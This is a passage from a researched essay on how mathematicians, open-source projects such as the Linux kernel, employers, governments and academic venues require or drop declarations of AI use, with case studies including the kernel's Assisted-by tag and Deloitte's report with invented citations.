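The strongest objection to requiring a declaration of AI use applies only to mathematics and some kinds of software. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the axioms. The result is the same whether a professor or a model wrote the proof. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read 17 million lines, and knowing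 who wrote which of them would not make the theorem any more certain.

Guo holds that the standard of correctness should be the same with or without AI. In *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the goal is to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. If that is the only goal, a checked proof needs no declaration of AI use.

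The objection is right about the proof itself. It is weaker for the statement being proved, because someone has to translate the theorem into Lean, and the computer cannot check whether the translation means what the mathematicians intended. For example, if a careless definition requires a number to be both even and odd, no such number exists, so any claim about all such numbers can be proved in Lean, and the "theorem" is empty. The Leiden Declaration also identifies translation as the difficulty with formal proofs. Many experts compare the formal and original statements of famous results, but for an ordinary lemma, readers need to know whether a person wrote or at least read the formal statement, or whether a model supplied both the statement and the proof.

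Universities hire and promote mathematicians for their theorems, but a Lean file doesn't show who thought of the argument. Guo would go further than declaration and give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. That would reward people for choosing the problem or seeing it in a new way, but as the tools improved, a paper would lose merit every year unless evaluators compared it with the tools available when it was published. Etingof and Gerovitch expect mathematicians to care less about priority and publication records, and suggest that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination when they hire. If that happens, declarations will matter less for credit, but for now committees still read publication lists.

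Checking a proof doesn't explain it either. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) describes theorems and proofs as the residue of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of its AI's proof of the Yang–Mills problem, a question about the equations of particle physics, while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. *No. 031* (Torres, 2026) notes that the mathematician Terence Tao has set up a public project to repair unclear proofs and incomplete citations in OpenAI's October papers. A declaration can state whether any human author understands the argument. The Leiden Declaration suggests that organisations could go further and require a human description of the central ideas.

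A computer check also doesn't verify that a proof credits the work it builds on. Silicon Reckoner reports that OpenAI failed to cite a relevant earlier work in the first problem of its paper "Ten advances". Declarations can't fully fix this. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, points out that mathematicians normally cite only the results they use directly, so credit for older human work fades as more AI-made proofs build on it.

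Unpublished work is harder still, because there is nothing to cite. Suppose a doctoral student discusses a half-finished proof with a chatbot for several months, and another group then publishes the same key lemma, which a model from the same company suggested to them. The lemma is correct in both versions, and the most likely explanation is that the model found the obvious next step twice. But the student can't know that, and neither can an editor who has to decide whether the two discoveries were independent. Mathematicians used to settle such questions by asking who had talked to whom. Now they need to know which model the group used, when it produced the lemma, and what papers, drafts or notes it had been given.

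## Applying the rules of open-source projects

Software maintainers worry less than mathematicians about who had an idea first. They have to decide whether to merge a change and then keep it working for years. In June 2025 Sasha Levin, who works on the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), told a conference that he had used a language model to write a kernel patch. Corbet (2025) reports in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that this surprised several developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch. Jonathan Corbet covers the kernel for the news site LWN and maintains the kernel's documentation.

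A patch's origin matters even when the code is good enough to merge, largely because of the demands on reviewers' time. Al Viro, a veteran kernel developer, called language models "a force multiplier" for people who had for years been sending in machine-generated patches they didn't understand. David Hildenbrand, another developer, expected to meet contributors who couldn't explain their own code and would paste his questions into the tool that wrote it, leaving him to teach the kernel to a chatbot through them.

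The other worry was licensing, because kernel code must be compatible with version 2 of the GNU General Public License (GPL). Michal Hocko asked how maintainers could know whether a model's output was compatible, and Levin answered that the submitter's signature on the Developer Certificate of Origin covers this. Corbet pointed out that submitters are no better able than maintainers to know where a model got its code. The signature establishes who is responsible but does not make copied code less likely, so some developers also wanted a record of which patches to search if someone made a copyright claim.

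### What 281 policies require

Hora and colleagues searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub for AI policies and found them in 245. They added 36 policies from well-known projects and organisations, such as the Linux kernel and the Apache Software Foundation. About seven in eight of the popular repositories had no policy that the search could find, so their contributors have to ask or guess.

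Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code, 14.9% forbid it, and the rest don't address code. Projects are stricter about conversation, with 27.8% forbidding AI in comments, discussions and reviews and about half as many allowing it. Vector, a tool for collecting logs, encourages contributors to code with AI but tells them to "keep conversations human". Someone who lets an agent write both the code and the replies to reviewers can therefore follow a project's rule on code while breaking its rule on conversation.

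Of all the policies, 137 (48.8%) require contributors to declare AI use, and 13 (4.6%) explicitly waive declaration. The first figure may be slightly high, because it is hard to separate policies that ask for disclosure from those that require it. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, the smaller May 2026 study by two of the same researchers, lists Electron among the projects that require disclosure, although Electron only encourages it.

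Projects that specify where to put the declaration mostly choose the pull request description (65% of the places named) or the commit message (27%). Reviewers read the description before they merge, and the commit message stays with the code permanently. A few projects ask for both. Few projects ask for the extent of AI use or the model's version, so one sentence naming the tool and what it did would satisfy most policies.

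The May study covered 118 policies and found that 78% allowed AI and 22% discouraged it. Tolerance may have grown since then, but the two studies didn't measure quite the same thing. The "discouraged" group in May included Mastodon, a social network whose maintainers wrote that they "generally do not encourage" AI, while the later study counted policies that forbid it. The later sample also included less popular projects. The share of policies that require a declaration has hardly changed from 51% in May.

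Individual policies change quickly, however. Hora and colleagues followed 92 files devoted entirely to AI rules. Maintainers created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half of the 92, sometimes to add or tighten a disclosure rule. A contributor who read a project's policy months ago should reread it before sending a patch.

### Declaring a level

A few projects ask contributors to assign the whole pull request one of three levels of AI use. PicoClaw, an AI agent that its developers built largely with AI, distinguishes code that AI wrote and the contributor reviewed, code that AI drafted and the contributor significantly modified, and code that a person mostly wrote. Kornia, a computer vision library, uses "human-written", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". The maintainers of SHAP, a library for explaining models' predictions, instruct Claude to log its own part as "autonomous",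 "assisted" or "advised".

The example patch gets a different label from each.

| Project | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PicoClaw | Mostly AI-generated | The agent drafted the code and she changed a good part of it |
| Kornia | AI-generated | The agent produced most of the code |
| SHAP | Assisted | The agent wrote code under her direction |

All three labels are fair, but a maintainer who saw only "AI-generated" would picture a different patch from one who saw only "assisted". Kornia's maintainers admit that the boundary is fuzzy and promise not to punish contributors who choose the wrong label. PicoClaw's levels have a worse gap, because even "fully AI-generated" means that the contributor reviewed and validated the code. No level fits someone who ran the tests without reading the 70 unchanged lines.

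Hora and colleagues expect three-level schemes to spread. These schemes are quick to fill in and easy to count, but a maintainer who wants to know where to start reading still needs a sentence identifying the function the agent wrote.

### How Linux came to ask for a tag

After the surprise over Levin's patch, kernel developers proposed several commit trailers, which they call tags, to mark AI use. David Alan Gilbert wanted a "Generated-by" tag on every patch that a tool had produced, even those from long-used tools like Coccinelle, which rewrites code by fixed rules. Levin wanted to reuse "Co-developed-by", a tag for human co-authors. Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested "Assisted-by", which implies a smaller contribution.

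Ryabitsev would have preferred to put the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches, rather than in the tags. Jakub Kicinski agreed that the tool matters only during review, and called a permanent record of it "just free advertising". Kees Cook sided with them at first, but changed his mind because a tag would help if kernel developers ever had to find every patch from one tool. Steven Rostedt thought tags could also show whether a tool kept introducing the same kind of bug.

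They did not agree on a threshold either. Levin asked whether code completion counted. Rostedt proposed that developers disclose AI use whenever AI "creates any algorithm" for them. If the worry is code that nobody understands, this threshold fits better than any line count. It would still miss a change like Debian's in OpenSSL, which only disabled two lines.

Levin wrote up the agreed rule after the Maintainers Summit of December 2025, a yearly meeting of about 30 leading developers. In its first form, Levin's patch *README* put the guidance in the file that greets newcomers to the kernel. Corbet asked him to move it to a separate document, waited some weeks for objections and then wrote: "Nobody screamed ... applied, thanks." The rule had three main parts:

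- Contributions involving AI should carry an "Assisted-by" tag with the agent's name and the model's version, for example `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`.
- Contributors could add specialised analysis tools, such as the last two in that example, but should leave out basic ones: git, the compiler gcc, the build tool make, and editors.
- AI agents must not add "Signed-off-by", the tag with which a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, because only a human can legally do so. The person who submits the patch reviews the AI's code, checks the licence and signs.

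The exemption for editors left Levin's question open, since many editors now complete code with a language model. The document shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026. According to *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026), Levin had promised to put the consensus in writing but not to enforce it.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the last word on what goes into it, had been doubtful from the start. At the 2025 summit he thought a note in the ordinary text of the commit message would do. In January, when Lorenzo Stoakes wanted the document to be firmer about low-quality AI patches, Torvalds replied that documentation would never stop them, because the people who send them don't label them. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), he wanted the guidance to treat AI as just a tool and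 to stay out of the wider fight over AI.

### How Linux dropped it

The rule lasted about six months in its original form. On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, a senior kernel developer, proposed replacing the agent's name and version with a plain `Assisted-by: LLM` (large language model). Brauner (2026) argued in the patch *coding-assistants* that the old format gave software companies free advertising "while adding little or no useful information". In a reply on the kernel's mailing list, Carvalho Chehab (2026) quotes Theodore Ts'o's more practical objection that some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public.

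The next day Jeff Layton proposed scrapping the requirement. He said that many people ignored the tag, that it advertised products, and that nobody had explained why the kernel was collecting the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, objected. He only wanted a "signal" that someone had used a model, so that he could review the patch accordingly, and said contributors could invent a name if they liked (quoted in Layton, 2026). Others thought the signal was too crude. One developer's mock examples ranged from a translated commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Jori Koolstra argued that reviewers need to know what the model did, and asked whether the kernel would have to tag AI review tools too.

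Brauner's shorter tag was chosen, and Corbet (2026) circulated it for approval on 22 July. He mentioned that at least one maintainer was stripping "Assisted-by" tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the change would be enough to stop this. When a maintainer strips the tag, the kernel's history doesn't record the AI use, even if the contributor followed the rule. In the same thread Ryabitsev described a more detailed version, `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, which he had easily taught his agent to add. The kernel didn't adopt it, though the three words in brackets address Koolstra's objection.

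The compromise was odd because the best reasons for a permanent tag, Cook's and Rostedt's, both depend on knowing which tool produced a patch. Once the tag no longer named the tool, it could only warn reviewers that AI was involved, and a line in the cover letter can do that just as well.

At the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague on 8 October, the developers agreed to drop the tag. Linux Stans reports that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the coming 7.3 release carried the tag, or about 10%, counting changes up to the seventh test version and excluding merges. That was double the share in July, but Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that 90% of contributors used language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash.

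At that rate, a reviewer learns almost nothing from a missing tag. Suppose AI helped with half of the changes and every tag was truthful. Then AI helped with about 7,400 of the 16,649 untagged changes, or 44%, so a missing tag would lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance of AI help only from 50% to 44%.

Shuah Khan still found the tag useful, but Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should have a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead. That would be a null declaration, which is more informative than declaring AI use when AI help is the norm, provided people are honest. Arnd Bergmann said he would find such a tag useful for deciding whom to spend time helping.

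Laurent Pinchart argued on the mailing list that the kernel still had to set expectations about AI, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds told him to give up compilers and write in assembler, and rejected "stupid rules that say 'you can't use tools for X'". But Pinchart was asking for a way to declare a tool, not to forbid it.

Levin posted the patch that removes the requirement on 9 October. By early November, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer had a section on attribution. It still bans AI signatures and requires submitters to review the code and take full responsibility for it. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, and summit participants suggested putting this in the cover letter.

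The current document also has a procedure for finding and fixing bugs with AI. The assistant should try to reproduce the bug, write a fix and test it, and explicitly state any step it could not complete. It must never send anything itself. So a contributor no longer has to declare the model, but she should say if nobody could test the fix, because that is more important for a reviewer to know.

LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) predicts two problems from dropping the tag. It will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a serious defect. And since US law gives no copyright in purely AI-generated material, companies might escape the GPL if nobody can tell which parts of the kernel people wrote. The debugging problem is real but small, because nine in ten changes had no tag anyway. The copyright argument is weaker. The tag never showed which lines a model had written, so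 it would have been poor evidence of what people wrote, and their copyright in their own lines doesn't depend on a label.

### The example patch from project to project

Other projects disagree about whether contributors must declare AI use and how they should word the declaration. The table applies each project's rules to the example patch as if the contributor had written it for that project.

| Project | May she submit it? | What she must declare |
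|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, April to July 2026 | Yes, with her own signature | The agent and model version, in a tag |
| Linux kernel, December 2026 | Yes, with her own signature | No tag; the summit suggested the cover letter |
| Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers | Yes | AI use, but not in an "Assisted-by" or co-author trailer |
| Nextcloud, a file-sharing system | Yes | AI use in the description, and an "Assisted-by" trailer on each commit |
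| Deno, which runs JavaScript programs | Yes | AI use, in the description |
| Python, the programming language | Yes | Nothing, though maintainers appreciate a note |
| Requests, a Python library for web requests | Yes, if she takes ownership of every line | Nothing, and she must remove AI co-author tags |
| systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux | Yes, if she did the thinking and can explain the code | Nothing, and she may not credit AI as an author |
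| NetBSD, an operating system | Only with the core developers' written approval | Her request for approval would reveal it |
| Gentoo, a version of Linux, and Zig, a programming language | No | Does not arise |

Kubernetes's policy, which Pinchart quoted in a thread that Maiolino (2026) preserves, forbids a line that Nextcloud requires. Some coding agents add themselves to the commit as a co-author unless told not to. Apache Kafka, a system for moving data between programs, accepts that co-author line as the declaration. RustPython asks for "Assisted-by" instead, and the Requests project asks contributors to remove the line. A contributor should therefore check what her agent has written in the commit message before she sends anything.

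Deno doesn't penalise contributors for using AI, but its maintainers reject pull requests if they suspect that someone has hidden it. They may therefore turn away a person who wrote every line by hand and can't prove it. The contributor with the example patch can easily avoid this with one sentence about AI use in the description.

The projects that ask for no declaration can be harder to satisfy. Requests requires contributors to take full ownership of every line, and systemd expects them to have done "all the thinking, planning and understanding" before they let a tool do the grunt work. She traced the bug and chose the fix, but the agent made the smaller choices, and if she has only run the tests, she can't honestly claim to have thought about those. She could send the patch to Deno today with a truthful note, but she should read the 70 lines before sending it to systemd.

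Gentoo's council cited copyright, quality and ethics as the reasons for its 2024 ban. A declaration helps mainly with quality, because reviewers then know to look harder. It doesn't make copied code legal or resolve objections to how companies train their models. Zig's rule covers prose as well as code, so an AI-written description would also break it. The contributor could still report the bug with her own diagnosis in her own words, which would give the maintainers the part of the work she did herself. However, a ban depends on honesty as much as a declaration rule does, and the contributors it is meant to stop have more reason to hide AI use, because admitting it would get their work rejected.

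### Judging the patch alone

The ClickHouse database project takes Torvalds's view to its logical conclusion and doesn't require contributors to disclose AI use, because it considers AI a normal developer's tool, like a keyboard or an operating system. Disclosure is also a poor measure of whether an author understands the code. A rule requiring it would apply to an expert who has a model type out a design she has worked through, but not to a beginner who copies code from a forum.

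Unlike ordinary tools such as compilers, AI models produce code that reviewers have to read. A compiler translates source code by fixed rules and nobody reviews the result, but a model writes the source code itself. When a person writes tidy code with careful comments, that care suggests they also thought about the hard cases. A model writes tidy code whether or not it has handled them, so a reviewer who knows that a model wrote the code can stop taking tidiness as evidence that the hard cases are handled.

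Maintainers could instead test understanding directly. Viro's condition was that for any patch, wherever it came from, "there must be somebody able to handle active questioning". This is a better test than a declaration, but it takes up maintainers' scarce time, and the contributors Hildenbrand describes can pass it for a while by relaying a chatbot's answers. A declaration takes much less time, but it works only for honest contributors.

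A project that asks only whether AI was used will probably repeat the kernel's experience. The contributor of the example patch could write: "An agent drafted the function that saves the settings. I rewrote the error handling and ran the tests, but I haven't checked what happens if two copies of the program save at once." The second sentence would be useful even if she had written all 120 lines herself, and maintainers could ask every contributor for such a statement without mentioning AI. They would still need the first sentence to decide, as Bergmann wanted to, how much time to spend explaining.

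## Setting and following rules at work

An employer usually owns the work, supplies the tools and can see how people use them, whereas an open-source maintainer who wants to know how a stranger made a patch has to ask. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the welfare system, may monitor business and personal use of its computer systems, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated in April 2026.

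Some employers also expect staff to use AI. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Staff to Be Rated on AI Usage in Yearly Performance Reviews* reports that KPMG, a large accounting and consulting firm, tracks employees' AI use through data from tools such as Microsoft's Copilot and will rate them on it in their 2026 reviews. This may give KPMG consultants a reason to exaggerate their AI use, whereas journal authors may worry that admitting it will count against them.

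Logs don't show whether an analyst checked a figure that Copilot gave her. A workplace declaration is therefore mostly an internal control that helps the next person decide how closely to review the work.

Clients and the public may need to know about AI use too, and employers often set separate rules for telling them. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) describes companies that require staff to tell a supervisor when they use AI but decide case by case whether to tell customers. Some companies need a client's consent before they include AI-generated content in that client's work, and the AI supplier's terms may also require disclosure.

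### Telling a manager or reviewer

Many organisations already require employees to review what AI produces for them. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues (2026), who write for the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, ask whether employees should also have to disclose AI-generated content. The firm proposes a test in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide. Users would identify the AI-generated parts of a document before sharing it if AI generated a material portion, someone will rely on the document to make a decision, and a mistake or omission could affect that decision.

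The firm's main argument is that a reviewer may reasonably defer to a colleague who spent hours researching a memo, but should be slower to trust the memo if a model may have invented an exception to a rule or left out a limitation. This is persuasive because reviewers often check office work only as much as its author's reputation seems to require. The "material portion" condition is the weak part of the test, because it would exempt a twenty-page memo in which a model supplied only the filing deadline. The other two conditions alone would cover that memo.

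Australia's Department of Finance, which oversees government spending, has written rules for its own staff. IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules* dates the two released versions to March and April 2026. Under the Department of Finance guidance, staff must disclose AI use in any of these cases:

- AI-generated content significantly influences policy, advice or operations
- readers could reasonably mistake the content for a person's work, particularly if it refers to real people, places or events
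- no subject expert has reviewed the content
- the law or ethics requires disclosure

Staff don't have to disclose AI help with routine drafting or summarising if a staff member has reviewed and approved the result. Low-risk internal content is also exempt, as are marked drafts that will be substantially edited.

These rules overlap awkwardly. Readers could mistake almost any competent AI text for a person's, so the second case, taken literally, removes the exemption for routine drafting. The third case is the most useful because it depends on how much checking people did.

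Suppose the contributor of the example patch works for the department and the program is internal. If she has run the tests but nobody has read the agent's 70 unchanged lines, she must disclose the agent because no expert has reviewed them. If a colleague then reads and approves the patch, that reason no longer applies, and the patch starts to look like exempt routine drafting. But the colleague was the person who most needed to know, so the rule works only if she discloses the agent when she asks for the review.

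### Extra sign-off for AI-assisted code

Amazon is the best-known example of a company reported to require extra approval for AI-assisted code, but it denies having such a rule. In March 2026 its retail website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. Fortune (2026) described an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly planned new safeguards, including sign-off by more senior engineers. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would need that sign-off for all AI-assisted changes.

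Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) covers both this denial and the leaked documents. The Financial Times saw two versions of a briefing for the meeting about the outages, and only the earlier one named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. CNBC reported a note in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. Amazon confirms only that it updated its internal guidance. Its engineers may face more scrutiny, but nobody outside the company can say what triggers it.

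Any such rule would depend on engineers declaring their use of AI, unless the company's tools marked AI-assisted changes automatically. An engineer in a hurry could avoid waiting for a senior colleague by not mentioning the AI. The wording would also matter. A rule about AI-written code would not have covered the one incident that Amazon acknowledges, though a rule about AI-assisted changes might have if the engineer had considered reading an AI's answer to be assistance.

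GitLab, whose platform programmers use to store and review code, avoids that difficulty for at least one of its engineering groups. Under GitLab's *AI in Developer Experience*, all code goes through standard review whether or not AI helped to write it, so nobody gets a faster review by not mentioning AI. But reviewers who know nothing else about a change will check it equally hard whether its author understands it or has never read it.

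GitLab asks outside contributors about AI through a checkbox in the description of each proposed change. Staff added it "silently" when the company began accepting AI-generated contributions, because they did not want to add to the automated messages that contributors already receive, according to *Add AI checkbox for community contributions*. Under GitLab's *Use of AI*, outsiders who contribute documentation must comply with the Developer Certificate of Origin or a contributor licence agreement, while employees follow an internal handbook.

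### What a company's share of AI-written code means

Technology companies often announce how much of their code AI writes. In June 2024, Google researchers reported that AI supplied 50% of code characters at the company. They divided the characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions by the total of those and the characters engineers typed, leaving out copied and pasted text. That October, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Both figures are long out of date, but they show that two honest counts at one company can differ widely.

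By the June method, the AI's share of the example patch would be about 67%, assuming lines of equal length, because the contributor accepted 100 lines, typed 20 of her own and retyped 30. This differs from both the AI's 83% share of the first draft and the 58% that survived.

Even a carefully defined share of AI-written code is an average. If AI writes half of a company's code, every change may be half AI-written, or half the changes may be entirely AI-written and the rest not at all. An engineer reviewing one change can't tell from the share how much of it AI wrote, or whether its author read it. The Amazon incident wouldn't show up in the share either, because an engineer who acts on an AI's bad advice adds nothing to it.

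### Employees who don't say

KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a report published in 2025, and reported that 57% of employees had hidden their use of AI and presented AI-generated work as their own. That figure combines two admissions of different seriousness, so it may include both someone who didn't mention that a chatbot had shortened an email and someone who handed in a report that a chatbot wrote. The true figure could be higher, because people were describing their own conduct.

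According to *Privacy Tip #493* (Freedman, 2026), which summarises Verizon's annual report on data breaches, 67% of users in companies use AI tools for work on their employer's devices that the employer does not provide. In 2025 this was the third most common non-malicious action by insiders in Verizon's data on information leaving companies. The figure measures which tools people used, not whether they hid their use. A manager may know that a draft came from an employee's private ChatGPT account, but the employer's own AI tools keep no record of that work, so employers largely lose their advantage over open-source maintainers.

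Debevoise's lawyers warn in the Chambers guide that strict bans on AI may drive staff to unapproved tools on personal devices, where the employer cannot supervise the work or keep records of it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, under which jobseekers can lose welfare payments for not meeting their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

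Deloitte did ask permission to use AI for one purpose. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that its client had agreed to a tool based on ChatGPT, running on the client's own systems, to help analyse the framework's computer code. Just before issuing the report, however, the consultants also used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format their source list and draft citations. Deloitte's staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

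The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that don't exist. The department's correspondence, released as Rishniw's *Urgent response requested* (2025), includes a journalist's enquiry of 22 August about two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that she never wrote them. Fortune (2025) reported that the report also contained invented quotations attributed to a federal judge.

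Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had advised its client of the "nature and cause" of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the client department, disputed this on 8 September. She wrote that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never attributed them to AI. She asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11 because of the faults in the report and because Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte repaid the instalment, which was a little over a fifth of the total price.

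The corrected report of 26 September did declare the use of AI. According to Deloitte's covering letter, the methodology sections now recorded the AI tool that the client had approved for the technical work. The letter did not mention the AI that had completed the citations, which was the use that had gone wrong. Deloitte (2025) apologised on 14 October for not following "appropriate review and oversight processes". By December the Department of Finance was reviewing the firm's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). The client department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 to make further corrections, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

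The consultants may not have thought they had anything to declare. Formatting references sounds like clerical work, and the publisher John Benjamins exempts it from declaration. But the consultants also asked the AI to complete the citations, so it could invent missing details.

A declaration might have prompted the client to look up each book in a library catalogue. But a declaration alone would not have been enough, because Deloitte's team knew about the AI and still let the false references through.

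### Declaring AI use in a contract

Deloitte signed its contract about three months before the Australian government published model clauses on suppliers' use of AI. *Legal update no. 327*, from the government's legal service, AGS, dates the clauses to 17 March 2025. According to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025), the clauses require suppliers to check an AI system's output, keep records and get the buyer's approval to use the system for the intended purpose.

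The Department of Finance says its templates for agencies hiring consultants now include similar terms. An agency first chooses whether to allow AI. If it does, bidders must state which systems they will use, how and to what extent, and how they will handle data. The winning bidder may use only the systems the agency approved, and must check the output and keep detailed records. The department's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) reminds agencies that excluding AI could make a project slower and more expensive. Oberon Review reported that further clauses planned for government contracts would make consultants fully responsible for their services, whether or not they used AI.

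Journals ask for a declaration when the work is finished, but these clients get one before it starts and can refuse. An early declaration can miss uses that come up later. Deloitte's consultants turned to AI for the citations at the end, and a bidder writing a quote months earlier would probably not have listed that use. If the client approves only a system, a consultant allowed to analyse code with ChatGPT could argue that the permission also covers citations. The model clauses tie approval to a purpose as well, so the consultant has to ask again.

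DWP also requires more from its suppliers than from its own staff. Suppliers must declare where they used AI and which tools, and provide evidence of how they got the output. Staff must check AI output, but they have to declare that they used AI only if someone asks, for example through a freedom of information request or an internal assurance check.

### Telling the public

A separate rule requires DWP staff to list an AI tool in a government register if it interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public, unless staff obtain an exemption. The register describes tools, not individual documents, so a claimant could learn from it that DWP uses a model to sort letters, but not whether the model sorted hers.

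Britain's official communicators have a looser rule. Under Government Communications' *Generative AI policy*, they will clearly tell people when they are dealing with an AI service instead of a person. They will "carefully consider" other uses and declare them when this supports a campaign's key messages. This criterion serves the campaign and doesn't mention the interest of readers who want to know, for example, whether the family in a vaccination poster exists.

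GitLab's *Use of generative AI*, a public notice covering its whole documentation site, says that AI helped create some of the content and that staff review all of it. Readers can't tell from this whether AI helped create a particular page. The notice is more useful about translations. It says that AI-assisted translations may appear before anyone has reviewed them and that the English version is authoritative, so readers know to check the English before following a translated instruction to delete a database.

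### The written rules compared

The table sets these rules side by side, with Debevoise's test as a proposal from a professional-services firm.

| Rule | What triggers a declaration | Who receives it | What checking follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debevoise's proposed test | A material AI-generated part that could affect a decision | Whoever receives the document | Closer review of the AI's parts |
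| Department of Finance, staff | Influence on decisions, text that could pass for a person's, or no expert review | Set by national guidance on records | Staff review all AI output |
| Department of Finance, consultants | A bid for work in which the client allows AI | The client, before work starts | The consultant checks output and keeps records |
| DWP, staff | A request | Whoever asks | The user checks accuracy |
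| DWP, suppliers | Any use on DWP business | DWP | The supplier checks accuracy and provides evidence |
| GitLab, outside contributors | AI-generated content | GitLab, through a checkbox | Review by GitLab staff |

Both governments ask more of outsiders than of employees, probably because a department can inspect its own computers but not a consultant's. That is reasonable for protecting data but does less for accuracy, since a civil servant who asks Copilot to complete the footnotes in a ministerial briefing can also get invented books. At DWP she would have to check the footnotes but would not have to mention the AI unless someone asked, and the minister's office would have no particular reason to ask.

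## Writing the declaration and keeping the record behind it

Most AI declarations that computer scientists write now are a few sentences about using AI to polish the text. Mohapatra and Pruthi collected 13,867 declarations from 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 accepted at EMNLP 2025, a leading conference on language processing. They used a Google model to find and sort the statements, after comparing its work with human readers' on samples of 100.

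| | ICLR 2026 | EMNLP 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a declaration | 64% | 40% |
| Declarations that mention editing the paper | 96.5% | 81.4% |
| Declarations that mention code | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Declarations that mention synthetic data | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Declarations in which authors accept responsibility | 23% | 2% |

In the survey, 71% of readers expected authors to accept responsibility explicitly, and 62% wanted to know how people had overseen the AI. They rated generating synthetic data as the task that most needed declaring, and editing as among those that least needed it.

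The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Few papers involve synthetic data, whereas almost anyone may use AI to polish a paragraph. For ICLR, the model also had instructions to look for a dedicated statement and skip mentions of AI in the methods section, so the 2.1% would exclude teams that described their synthetic data there, as most journals prefer.

### Complying without informing anyone

Ninety-five ICLR submissions with no authors in common contained the same statement, word for word. Detection software flagged it as AI-written, so a chatbot may well have composed it. In the statement, the authors report that a model improved their language, deny that it had any part in the ideas, methods or analysis, and take full responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that this covers every detail their respondents expected. The statement may be true of all 95 papers, but it gives a reviewer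 no reason to read any part of them more carefully.

As a quick test, a sentence in a declaration is too general if it could appear unchanged in an unrelated paper. Many rules accept such sentences because they ask only for the tool and its purpose, and "We used ChatGPT to improve the language" gives both. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* points out that such a statement can meet a formal requirement while telling readers very little about what happened. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) report that a professor who edits and reviews papers had a similar worry that a phrase like "used to improve grammar" can hide a much larger role for AI.

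### What to name

The July 2026 consultation by Weaver and colleagues proposes 18 standard names for tasks, so that readers and software can compare declarations. The proposed threshold, not the list, determines which uses authors must declare. The list omits project management and funding applications because AI use there is unlikely to affect what an article reports. The table groups the 18 tasks by stage and matches them to the example paper.

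| Stage | Categories | Example paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and literature | Idea generation; hypothesis development; literature search; literature summarisation | The hypothesis, and probably the screening |
| Design | Study or experiment design; data collection methodology; data analysis plan | None |
| Data | Data collection; data creation; data cleaning, preprocessing or auditing | Possibly the screening |
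| Code and analysis | Code generation, refinement or auditing; quantitative analysis; qualitative analysis | The 1,800 lines of code |
| Presentation | Data visualisation; figure or image generation; drafting text; translation; editing or rewriting, including reference lists | The polishing |

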